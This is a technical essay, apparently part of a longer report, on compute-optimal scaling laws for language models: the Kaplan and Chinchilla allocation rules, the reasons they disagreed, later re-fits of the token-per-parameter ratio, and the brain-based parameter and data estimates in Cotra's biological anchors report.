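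Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language model tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4. It also predicted text better in all 19 parts of a large mixed collection, but that comparison is less certain because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to include some of the test passages. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, so running it takes about a quarter as much compute.

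The additive law explains the result well. It predicts that Gopher's loss is about 0.06 nats higher than Chinchilla's, because Gopher's parameter term is 0.03 nats smaller but its data term is 0.09 nats larger.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than their split between parameters and data. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and in smaller experiments these changes lowered the loss on their own. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training two models with the same settings and 10^21 FLOP each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, as their first approach advised, and the other had 4.7 billion, the size they calculated from Kaplan and colleagues' rule. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Together, the two tests are good evidence that models of the time were too large for their compute, but weaker evidence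 for the exact exponent, since Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable pair at large scale. The best model size also appeared to grow more slowly at the highest budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their own rule might overestimate the best size of very large models.

### The two rules at three budgets

The table compares Kaplan and colleagues' compute rule with Hoffmann and colleagues' first approach. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates the Kaplan rule in FLOP as N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27. The Hoffmann figures are interpolated from Hoffmann and colleagues' published projections.

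| Compute (FLOP) | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Kaplan | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 |
| 10^21 | Hoffmann | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
| 10^24 | Kaplan | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 0.12 |
| 10^24 | Hoffmann | 88 billion | 1.9 trillion | 21 |
| 10^27 | Kaplan | 180 trillion | 900 billion | 0.005 |
| 10^27 | Hoffmann | 2.8 trillion | 60 trillion | 21 |

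The two rules' parameter counts differ by less than a factor of three at 10^21 FLOP and by a factor of about 65 at 10^27, and so do their data counts. Over this range, Kaplan and colleagues' rule multiplies the data by 42 and the parameters by about 24,000, while Hoffmann and colleagues' rule multiplies each by about 1,000.

The table gives 7.7 billion parameters for the Kaplan rule at 10^21 FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues tested a model with 4.7 billion. The difference comes from how one counts compute. Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule for training with very small batches, and training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute. Applying the rule to half of the 10^21 FLOP gives 4.7 billion. Halving the compute lowers the parameter count by 40 percent at every budget but does not change the exponent.

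Developers followed the Kaplan rule only partly. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 300 billion parameters under the other way of counting. GPT-3 was much smaller than either figure and was trained on more data.

Gundlach and colleagues also derive a formula for how much compute the Kaplan split wastes, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' additive law is exactly right. By this formula, a model that follows the Kaplan rule needs 1.8 times as much compute as one with the optimal split at 10^21 FLOP, about 18 times as much at 10^24 and about 380 times at 10^27. The last figure depends on an extrapolation far beyond the fitted runs, and the original constants put more of the budget into data than the other two approaches do. Still, a wrong exponent can waste a lot of compute at large scales, even if it fits well at the sizes where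 researchers measured it.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule explained why their allocation exponent differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. The losses would have been lower if the schedule had ended at those points. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule poorly matched to the length of the run raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the allocation exponent.

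Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They recreated Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, got a similar exponent, and then corrected one suspected fault at a time. They used over 900 training runs, 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two text datasets. The table shows the results for the larger dataset; the other dataset gave similar results. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

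| Set-up | Allocation exponent a | Range of best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up | 0.84 | 8–1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.71 | 9–232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7–50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10–39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 | 14–16 |

The right comparison for the starting exponent of 0.84 is the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they corrected for batch size. The last column shows how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the compute budget. In the original set-up, the ratio seemed to fall from over 1,500 at the smallest budget to 8 at the largest. After all the corrections, it stayed almost constant.

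The largest change came from the last layer, which multiplies the network's final internal vector by a large matrix to produce a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts of both parameters and compute. It holds 94 percent of the parameters that take part in matrix multiplication in the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained, and 8 percent in the largest.

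The second fault concerns warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was longer than the entire optimal training run. These models could learn efficiently only after the warm-up ended, so they seemed to need far more data than they did. Because this inflated the data requirement at small budgets, the optimal amount of data appeared to grow slowly with budget and the optimal parameter count appeared to grow fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

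The third fault was using the same optimizer settings for all sizes. With half a million tokens in each batch, the best runs for small models had only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. After testing 642 combinations of settings on the smaller models, Porian and colleagues chose batches of about 40,000 tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. They also adjusted the learning rate and a setting that controls how long earlier gradients affect the optimizer's updates.

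Matching the learning rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed this as the explanation. The exponent in the final row is 0.50 without any decay, so decay is not necessary for their result. The tuned law also predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size, although it was fitted to budgets more than 20,000 times smaller.

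Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. They used their tuning runs to estimate what the exponent would have been with ideal settings for every ratio. It changed by less than 0.032, moving further from Kaplan and colleagues' value.

### How a counting convention bends an exponent

Kaplan and colleagues had a good reason to leave embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings make up most of the parameters in small models. With embeddings included, models with different numbers of layers followed different curves, but without them nearly all the models fell on one curve. The last layer used the same matrix of vectors, which is probably why Kaplan and colleagues left out that layer's compute too.

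Pearce and Song calculated how this choice affects the exponent. In models of similar shape, the embedding parameters grow in proportion to the network's width, and the other parameters in proportion to the cube of the width. So if N is the count without embeddings, the full count is

N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3),

and a fit to the sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models gives an ω of about 47,500. The second term makes up half the total when N is about 10 million and becomes negligible in large models.

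Suppose the true rule is 20 tokens for every parameter, so that the exponent a is 0.5 when all parameters are counted. A model with a million parameters outside the embeddings has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has 20 million. The total, and therefore the data, is 3.5 times as large for the second model. A researcher who leaves out the embeddings sees ten times the parameters, 3.5 times the data and 35 times the compute. Since 10 is about 35^0.65, the researcher finds an exponent of 0.65.

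The real distortion is larger because the researcher also uses the incomplete count to choose the best model for each budget, so embedding parameters lower the loss without appearing to use any compute. Pearce and Song derived an exact formula for the exponent this researcher would measure around any model size. The table gives the formula's values with the re-fitted constants, for which the true exponent is 0.51.

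| Parameters without embeddings | Share of parameters left out | Exponent measured at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10^7 | 51% | 0.85 |
| 10^8 | 18% | 0.61 |
| 10^9 | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10^10 | 1% | 0.52 |

With this way of counting, the relation between compute and the best model size is a curve on logarithmic axes, not the straight line of a power law. The curve is steepest among small models and flattens towards the true slope, but a straight line can still fit part of it well. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models covering Kaplan and colleagues' range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and 0.78 with the re-fitted ones, close to the published 0.73. At large sizes the two ways of counting give nearly the same number of parameters, but a line fitted to the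 small models still has the wrong slope when extended to those sizes.

Training runs on five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, gave an exponent for the growth of optimal model size with compute of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings. Four ways of setting and lowering the learning rate gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.58, so the method of counting parameters mattered more.

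Counting is the largest single cause in both explanations, but they differ on how much else was needed. Pearce and Song explain nearly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 by counting alone. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, correcting the count closed less than half of the gap between 0.84 and 0.50, and the long warm-up mattered almost as much. The explanations differ partly because Pearce and Song started from an exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch sizes but kept the incomplete count and the long warm-up, they got 0.72, close to the corrected value. Porian and colleagues' explanation has stronger support because they trained models at roughly the scale of the original study. Pearce and Song's experiments used about a thousandth as much compute, and their simulation applies the additive law to models far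 smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

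## How firmly the ratio of tokens to parameters is known

Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of about 20 tokens per parameter came from one set of training runs at DeepMind. Porian and colleagues got 14 to 16 using different text. Such a figure can be wrong in its level or in how it changes with model size. If the true level is 40, a forecaster who uses 20 will underestimate the data by half at every model size. An error in the trend grows as models get larger. If the data exponent γ is 0.9 instead of 1, the best ratio falls by a factor of 2.8 between a model with 10 billion parameters and a brain-sized one.

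An error in the ratio of tokens to parameters matters more to a forecaster than to a developer. Loss changes so little near the optimum that a developer who uses a ratio twice too high wastes only a few percent of a fixed compute budget. If a forecaster starts from a fixed parameter count, the same error doubles the estimated training compute.

### Errors in the original fit

Two of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute, but their fitted additive law gave about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to mistakes in the fit. DeepMind had not released the losses, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a published scatter plot. Each point's position gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. After leaving out five runs with very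 few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, they refitted the same formula to 240 of the more than 400 runs.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Parameter coefficient A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Data coefficient B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Data loss exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
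| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

One mistake was rounding β to 0.28 in the paper, when comments in its source file give 0.2849. With 10^11 tokens, the rounding raises the data term by about 13 percent. The other mistake was in the fitting program, where Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

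The early stop also explains the original paper's 80 percent interval for a, which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about 0.05 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide, using data independently extracted from another plot in the original paper.

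With the new constants, the additive law also gives about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute, and γ falls from about 1.2 to 0.95. All three methods now agree, but they use the same training runs, so a fault in those runs would affect all three. The ratio is also less certain at larger compute. At 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, the new fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

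### Miscounted parameters

The parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper do not match the layer sizes printed beside them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the counts for all 50 models with the standard formula and found differences of 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. A modified formula, with five attention matrices per layer instead of four, reproduced 44 of the 50 printed counts. When they repeated the fit with each of the three sets of counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

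They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the best ratio but left its trend flat.
- Adding the same number to every count tilted the trend. The largest addition, about 40 million, nearly doubles the smallest model but makes no difference to one with 16 billion parameters. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio rose with compute when they added parameters and fell when they subtracted them.
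- Inflating the small models while shrinking the large ones made the ratio rise with compute, and the opposite distortion made it fall.
- Random errors widened the uncertainty about tenfold at their largest, with little effect on the trend.

The serious errors are therefore those that affect small and large models unequally, as Kaplan and colleagues' omission of embedding parameters did.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, found in a single set of runs that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on whether the parameter count includes the embeddings and the output layer. Their models have up to about a billion parameters and pass binary signals between units.

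| Parameters counted | Best ratio at 3 × 10^17 FLOP | Best ratio at 10^19 FLOP | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vocabulary matrix | 25.1 | 4.7 | 0.75 |
| Output matrix only | 9.2 | 4.1 | 0.62 |
| Both | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.56 |

Even with every parameter counted, the best ratio for these models is far below 20. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have detected such a difference, because all their fits reuse the losses of one family of models trained on one dataset. Their result is good evidence that counting mistakes did not produce the figure of 20, but it doesn't show whether that figure holds for other training recipes.

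### When every run has the same ratio

Once 20 tokens per parameter had become standard, some researchers used that ratio for all the small runs from which they fitted new scaling laws. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that such runs can hardly separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data. If every run has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and the additive law becomes

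L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × k^(−β) × N^(−β).

Both terms now depend on N alone, and they rise and fall together. If α and β are equal, they merge into one:

L = E + ψ × N^(−α), where ψ = A + B × k^(−α).

The runs determine ψ, but not how much of it comes from A and how much from B. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and every run has 20 tokens per parameter. A law with A = 500 and B = 2,000 then predicts the same losses as a law with A = 1,000 and B = 573. When the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which is about 52 for the first law and 0.2 for the second. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not help us choose between them.

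α and β usually differ a little, so the two terms are not exactly parallel. But noise easily hides the difference, and the instability of the fit grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that, for Hoffmann and colleagues' gap of 0.06, runs at a single ratio give A a confidence interval about 10,000 times as wide as that of ψ.

They recommend spreading the ratios widely, and they derived a test of whether a planned set of runs does so. They applied it to 24 published designs, and 13 failed. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Only three of the failed designs used a single ratio. Another used ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, whereas an even split between 20 and 400 would pass. Most of the failed designs missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which leaves the two effects poorly separated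 but does not make the fitted law useless.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters, using two designs. The first used 12 ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The second combined 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied much more. Across four formulas and five collections of text, laws fitted to the second design predicted the losses of unseen models better than laws fitted to the first in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons.

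That percentage is less decisive than it looks, and the mathematical proof is stronger evidence than the experiment. The comparisons reuse the same training runs with different random starts of the fitting program. The design that did worse also had 12 ratios, so the experiment does not directly test the proof, which is about a single ratio. In a similar comparison on ten public sets of runs, some with models above a billion parameters, the more varied designs did better only about half the time.

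The experiment does show how much the design can affect the trend. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, and the varied design implied C^0.68. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise by a factor of about seven under the first exponent and fall by a factor of about twelve under the second. The fit to the varied design also put the irreducible loss at zero, so neither exponent is very reliable.

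### The method and the formula

Instead of fitting the whole law, many developers use Hoffmann and colleagues' second approach, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. But the true curve is lopsided when α and β differ, so the parabola puts the minimum slightly in the wrong place. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to losses calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' law and found an error of only about 4 percent.

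The error was much larger on real data from Meta's Llama 3 models, where some of the tested sizes were not centred on the minimum and some of the curves were nearly flat. Extrapolating the parabolas to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, gave a best token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the additive law. At fixed compute, more tokens means fewer parameters, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was 2.6 times as high. The mistake would waste only 6.5 percent of the budget, or about $1.4 million. When Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre and flat curves, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

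The additive law may itself be the wrong formula. It assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 published runs and 134 of their own and found that larger models gain more from extra data than the additive law allows. They added one exponent to represent this:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

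With k = 1, the new formula is the additive law. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two sets of runs, and the new formula was clearly better at predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. On the published set, its average error was 0.60 percent, against 2.34 percent for the additive law.

The equation for the best ratio keeps the same form under the new formula, but different fitted constants change the trend. On the published runs, the ratio rises very slowly with compute C under the additive law, as C^0.03, but falls as C^(−0.11) under the new formula. Slopes that Videau and colleagues measured without assuming either formula support the fall. One order of magnitude beyond the data, the two recommended ratios differ about tenfold. But on Videau and colleagues' own runs, the new formula implies a ratio that rises with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs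 are much closer to additive, so the new formula makes less difference there.

Even with the formula settled, more than one set of constants may fit the runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of runs for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They extrapolated the resulting laws to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the dataset, laws that fit equally well differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The best ratio is calculated from the same constants, so a good fit to small runs does not guarantee a reliable ratio for large ones.

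### Different data, tokens and networks

If Liu and Gore are right that both loss exponents are always one third, the best ratio does not change with scale. It equals (c_D/c_N)^3, where c_D is the coefficient of the data term and c_N that of the parameter term. Because of the cube, a 10 percent increase in c_D raises the best ratio by about a third. So even under this theory, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to one training recipe. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses 20 as a reference point but notes that the best ratio for its own models may differ because they use a different architecture, optimizer, tokenizer and data mix.

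Better data seems to lower the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. This may be because a model learns more from each good token, which leaves more of the compute budget for parameters.

Other kinds of data can also change the trend. Czech and colleagues list a model of mixed audio and text whose β is 1.56 times its α, and a model of several media whose β is 1.91 times its α. These give γ values of 0.64 and 0.52, so ten times the parameters would require only 4.4 or 3.3 times the data. For models that learn the written formulas of molecules, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports a best ratio that depends on the notation and falls steadily with compute, though only between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP.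 A forecaster who expects a brain-sized model to learn mostly from sound or video has little reason to assume the constant ratio found for text.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the length of a token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 320 models with conventional tokenizers and 988 that group bytes of text into longer units inside the network, with average lengths set anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes. At 10^20 FLOP, the best amount of data was about 60 bytes per parameter whatever the length of the token. That is 60 tokens per parameter if each token is one byte, 13 at the 4.57 bytes of a common tokenizer and 5 at 12 bytes. Longer tokens cover more text for the same compute, and it is best to split the saving equally between a larger model and more text. The parameter counts leave out embeddings, so 13 is not strictly comparable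 with 20, but the stability of the ratio in bytes is a good reason to state data requirements in bytes.

A sparse mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, because it contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. Its compute per token depends on the active count, while its capacity depends more on the total. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that at each of five compute budgets, using a smaller share of the experts raised the best total parameter count, lowered the best active count and lowered the loss. With compute fixed, halving the active parameters doubles the tokens and so quadruples the tokens per active parameter. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises with the number of experts at every budget.

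Conversions from brains to models usually assume a dense network. If the brain's rate of computation instead corresponds to the active parameters of a sparse model, the model needs more data per parameter than a dense network would.

Changes to the network may alter the rate at which loss falls with compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained transformers that gain layers partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21. The growing advantage is evidence that the exponents are not the same for all networks. To compare the designs fairly, Chen and colleagues had to fit the split between parameters and data separately for each one.

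### Why developers train past the optimum

The compute-optimal ratio minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. If a dense model processes T tokens over its working life, at 2N FLOP each, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT.

When a model will process many tokens in use, training a smaller model for longer takes less compute overall. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute, but running it would take half as much per token, so it would use less in total after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. By the same law, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of data.

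Nikhil Sardana and colleagues worked out this trade-off in general, but Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Sardana's group used the faulty constants from the original fit.

Scaling laws seem to hold well beyond the optimal ratio. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At each ratio, the loss above the irreducible level fell with compute at nearly the same rate, though it was higher for models trained past the optimum. From runs totalling 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. Four of the five runs in that fit used 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth, a very small model trained on 320 tokens per parameter,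 provided the spread of ratios that Kricheli and colleagues' argument requires.

The table gives the ratios for some well-known models whose weights anyone can download. The token count for the largest Llama 3 model is calculated from its training compute, and the other counts are those the models' developers have published.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
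| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 22, or 400 per active parameter |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |

The two Llama models trained on about the same amount of text, although one has 50 times as many parameters. Czech and colleagues note that developers often still train the largest model of a family near the compute optimum and train the smaller ones far past it. The high ratios of small models do not contradict the figure of 20, because their developers wanted to reduce the compute needed to run the models as well as to train them. But a developer that expected to run many copies of a brain-sized model would have the same reason to train past the optimum, and for a fixed parameter count the training compute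 would rise in proportion to the number of tokens.

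## From brain computation to parameters and data in the biological anchors report

Cotra's biological anchors report dates from July 2020, almost two years before Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter. Her rule for how much data a model needs draws on Kaplan and colleagues' measurements and on older learning theory. She applies the rule to a parameter count derived from the brain's rate of computation, so an error in that rate changes the estimates of both model size and data.

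### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s comes mainly from counting synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that the central estimate allows 1 to 10 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying the lowest of these values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 2 × 10^16. To reach 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, each signal would need about 50 FLOP even at the highest synapse count and signal rate.

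This calculation leaves out computation inside neurons. The brain has roughly a thousand synapses for every neuron, so this computation would dominate only if one neuron did over a thousand times as much computing as one synapse. Carlsmith considered many possible sources of extra computation, discussed them with experts and thought most of them unlikely, although many people suspect that an organ as impressive as the brain must do far more computing than this. The estimate depends on his judgement of which biological details matter, and nobody has built a working copy of a human brain to check it.

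### Why the model is ten times the brain

Cotra makes two adjustments to the brain figure. A transformative model would not need every human ability, so it might use only a tenth as much computation as a brain. But the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. Together, these adjustments raise the brain figure tenfold, so F, the computation needed to run the model, is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

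The factor of a hundred comes from comparing biology with human technologies unrelated to learning. Eyes have a higher resolution than cameras, and are smaller and cheaper to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but cost much more to manufacture. In a brief comparison, Paul Christiano, one of the report's advisers, found human artefacts worse by about one to three orders of magnitude in energy use and three to five in manufacturing cost. Cotra considers a brain's FLOP/s more like energy use. Using manufacturing cost instead would make the model about a hundred times larger again.

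The factor of ten is also the only part of the size estimate that reflects the state of AI in 2020. Cotra acknowledged to Filan that anyone could have made the synapse argument in 1950. She tried to make the distribution around the factor wide enough that ten more or ten fewer years of algorithmic progress would hardly change the overall picture.

Animals with smaller brains allow a rough check. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses, so by the same reasoning its brain performs about 10^12 FLOP/s. GPT-3 uses between 1 and 2 trillion FLOP per subjective second, about as much as a mouse, so with the factor of ten it should be less capable than a mouse. Cotra thinks this fits what the models of 2020 could do. Karnofsky cites Guille Costa, who compared AI systems with honeybees and concluded that the systems could probably do the most impressive things bees do. Neither comparison can distinguish a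 factor of 10 from a factor of 100, because language models and mice share very few tasks.

### From operations to parameters

To turn F into a parameter count, Cotra needs the number of FLOP per parameter in one forward pass and the number of passes per second. She puts the FLOP per parameter between about 1 and 100 for common types of network. Some image-processing networks use more, but she considers them less representative of a transformative model.

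For the number of passes, she uses a range of 0.1 to 10 per second, based on three comparisons with people:

- If a parameter is like a synapse, the network should use it about as often as a synapse fires, or 0.1 to 2 times a second.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second.
- People react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and professional gamers in about 100. A model that takes one action per pass would need 4 to 10 passes a second to keep up.

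Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10^16 by these values gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, with a logarithmic midpoint of 10^15. Cotra centres her estimate lower, at 3 × 10^14, by assuming about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. She reasons that researchers would try to get more computation out of each parameter because models with fewer parameters need less data.

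The table compares her assumptions with two real language models running at human reading speed, which is four to five tokens per second.

| Model | FLOP per parameter per pass | FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's low ratio | 1 | 0.1 | 10^17 |
| DeepSeek-V3, counting all parameters | 0.11 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^16 |
| GPT-3 | 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
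| Cotra's central ratio | – | 30 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Cotra's high ratio | 100 | 1,000 | 10^13 |

A network built like GPT-3 would have over three times as many parameters as Cotra's central estimate. Contrary to her expectation, researchers have also moved toward sparse mixture-of-experts models, which do less computation per parameter than dense ones. DeepSeek-V3, which uses about one in eighteen of its parameters at a time, does only 0.11 FLOP per parameter per pass, well below her range of 1 to 100. She mentions an early example of this design, Google's GShard, as an exception to the usual ratio.

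The amount of data that a data law predicts for a sparse model also depends heavily on whether one uses its active or total parameter count. A model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions that ran on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1.1 × 10^15 active parameters and 2 × 10^16 in total. Cotra's data law gives ten times as much data for the total count as for the active count. Kaplan and colleagues measured dense models, for which the two counts are the same, so their results do not show which one to use.

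The central estimate is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but this is not independent support for it. Carlsmith's central figure works out at 1 FLOP/s for each of 10^15 synapses. Cotra multiplies it by 10, the penalty for human engineering, and then divides by about 30, the operations per parameter, so her parameter count is bound to be about a third of that synapse count.

### The data law

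With F and N in hand, Cotra calculates the training compute as

training compute = F × H × K × N^γ,

where K × N^γ is the number of samples, with K about 1,700 and γ about 0.8, and H is the effective horizon length. (She writes P for the parameter count and α for the exponent.)

The exponent has two sources. One is learning theory, which, as Cotra told Filan, has long suggested that the number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A simple version of the argument counts the possible networks. If a computer stores each parameter in b bits, a network with N parameters has 2^(bN) possible settings. Suppose the task is to answer yes-or-no questions, that at least one setting answers them all correctly, and that training finds a setting with no errors on the training examples. The danger is that it finds a bad setting, one that would get more than a fraction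 ε of new questions wrong but happened to get all the training examples right. For any one bad setting, the probability of getting D random examples right is at most (1 − ε)^D, which is less than e^(−εD). The probability that any bad setting manages it is then at most

2^(bN) × e^(−εD).

To keep this below some small number δ, it is enough to have

D = (bN × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a large network, the term with δ is negligible, so D is proportional to N and γ is 1.

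The same formula gives a K that is far too high to be useful. With 16 bits per parameter and an error rate of 10 percent, it gives about 110 examples per parameter, while GPT-3 learned a great deal from 1.7 tokens per parameter. The formula gives an upper limit, because D examples are enough for even the hardest task of this type. The number of examples a real network needs could grow more slowly than this limit.

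Cotra's other source was measurement, mainly by Kaplan and colleagues, whose rule for avoiding overfitting has an exponent of 0.74. Her value of 0.8 lies between that and learning theory's exponent of 1, and she put a wide range around it because other architectures and kinds of data might behave differently. By the time of the interview, she could cite two more results that seemed to support Kaplan and colleagues' laws. GPT-3 had extended their curves to 175 billion parameters, and Henighan and colleagues had found similar scaling, with different constants, for images and other kinds of data. She also noted that these models had very similar architectures, so the results could not show much about different ones.

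Later experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, gave some further support. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that training compute still grew as a power of model size with a similar exponent, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. A K measured on text may therefore be badly wrong for other tasks even if γ is right.

The next table shows how many samples the law gives at different sizes.

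| Parameters | Samples | Samples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 27 |
| 1.75 × 10^11 (GPT-3) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 10 |
| 10^13 | 4.3 × 10^13 | 4.3 |
| 3 × 10^14 (brain-sized) | 6.5 × 10^14 | 2.2 |
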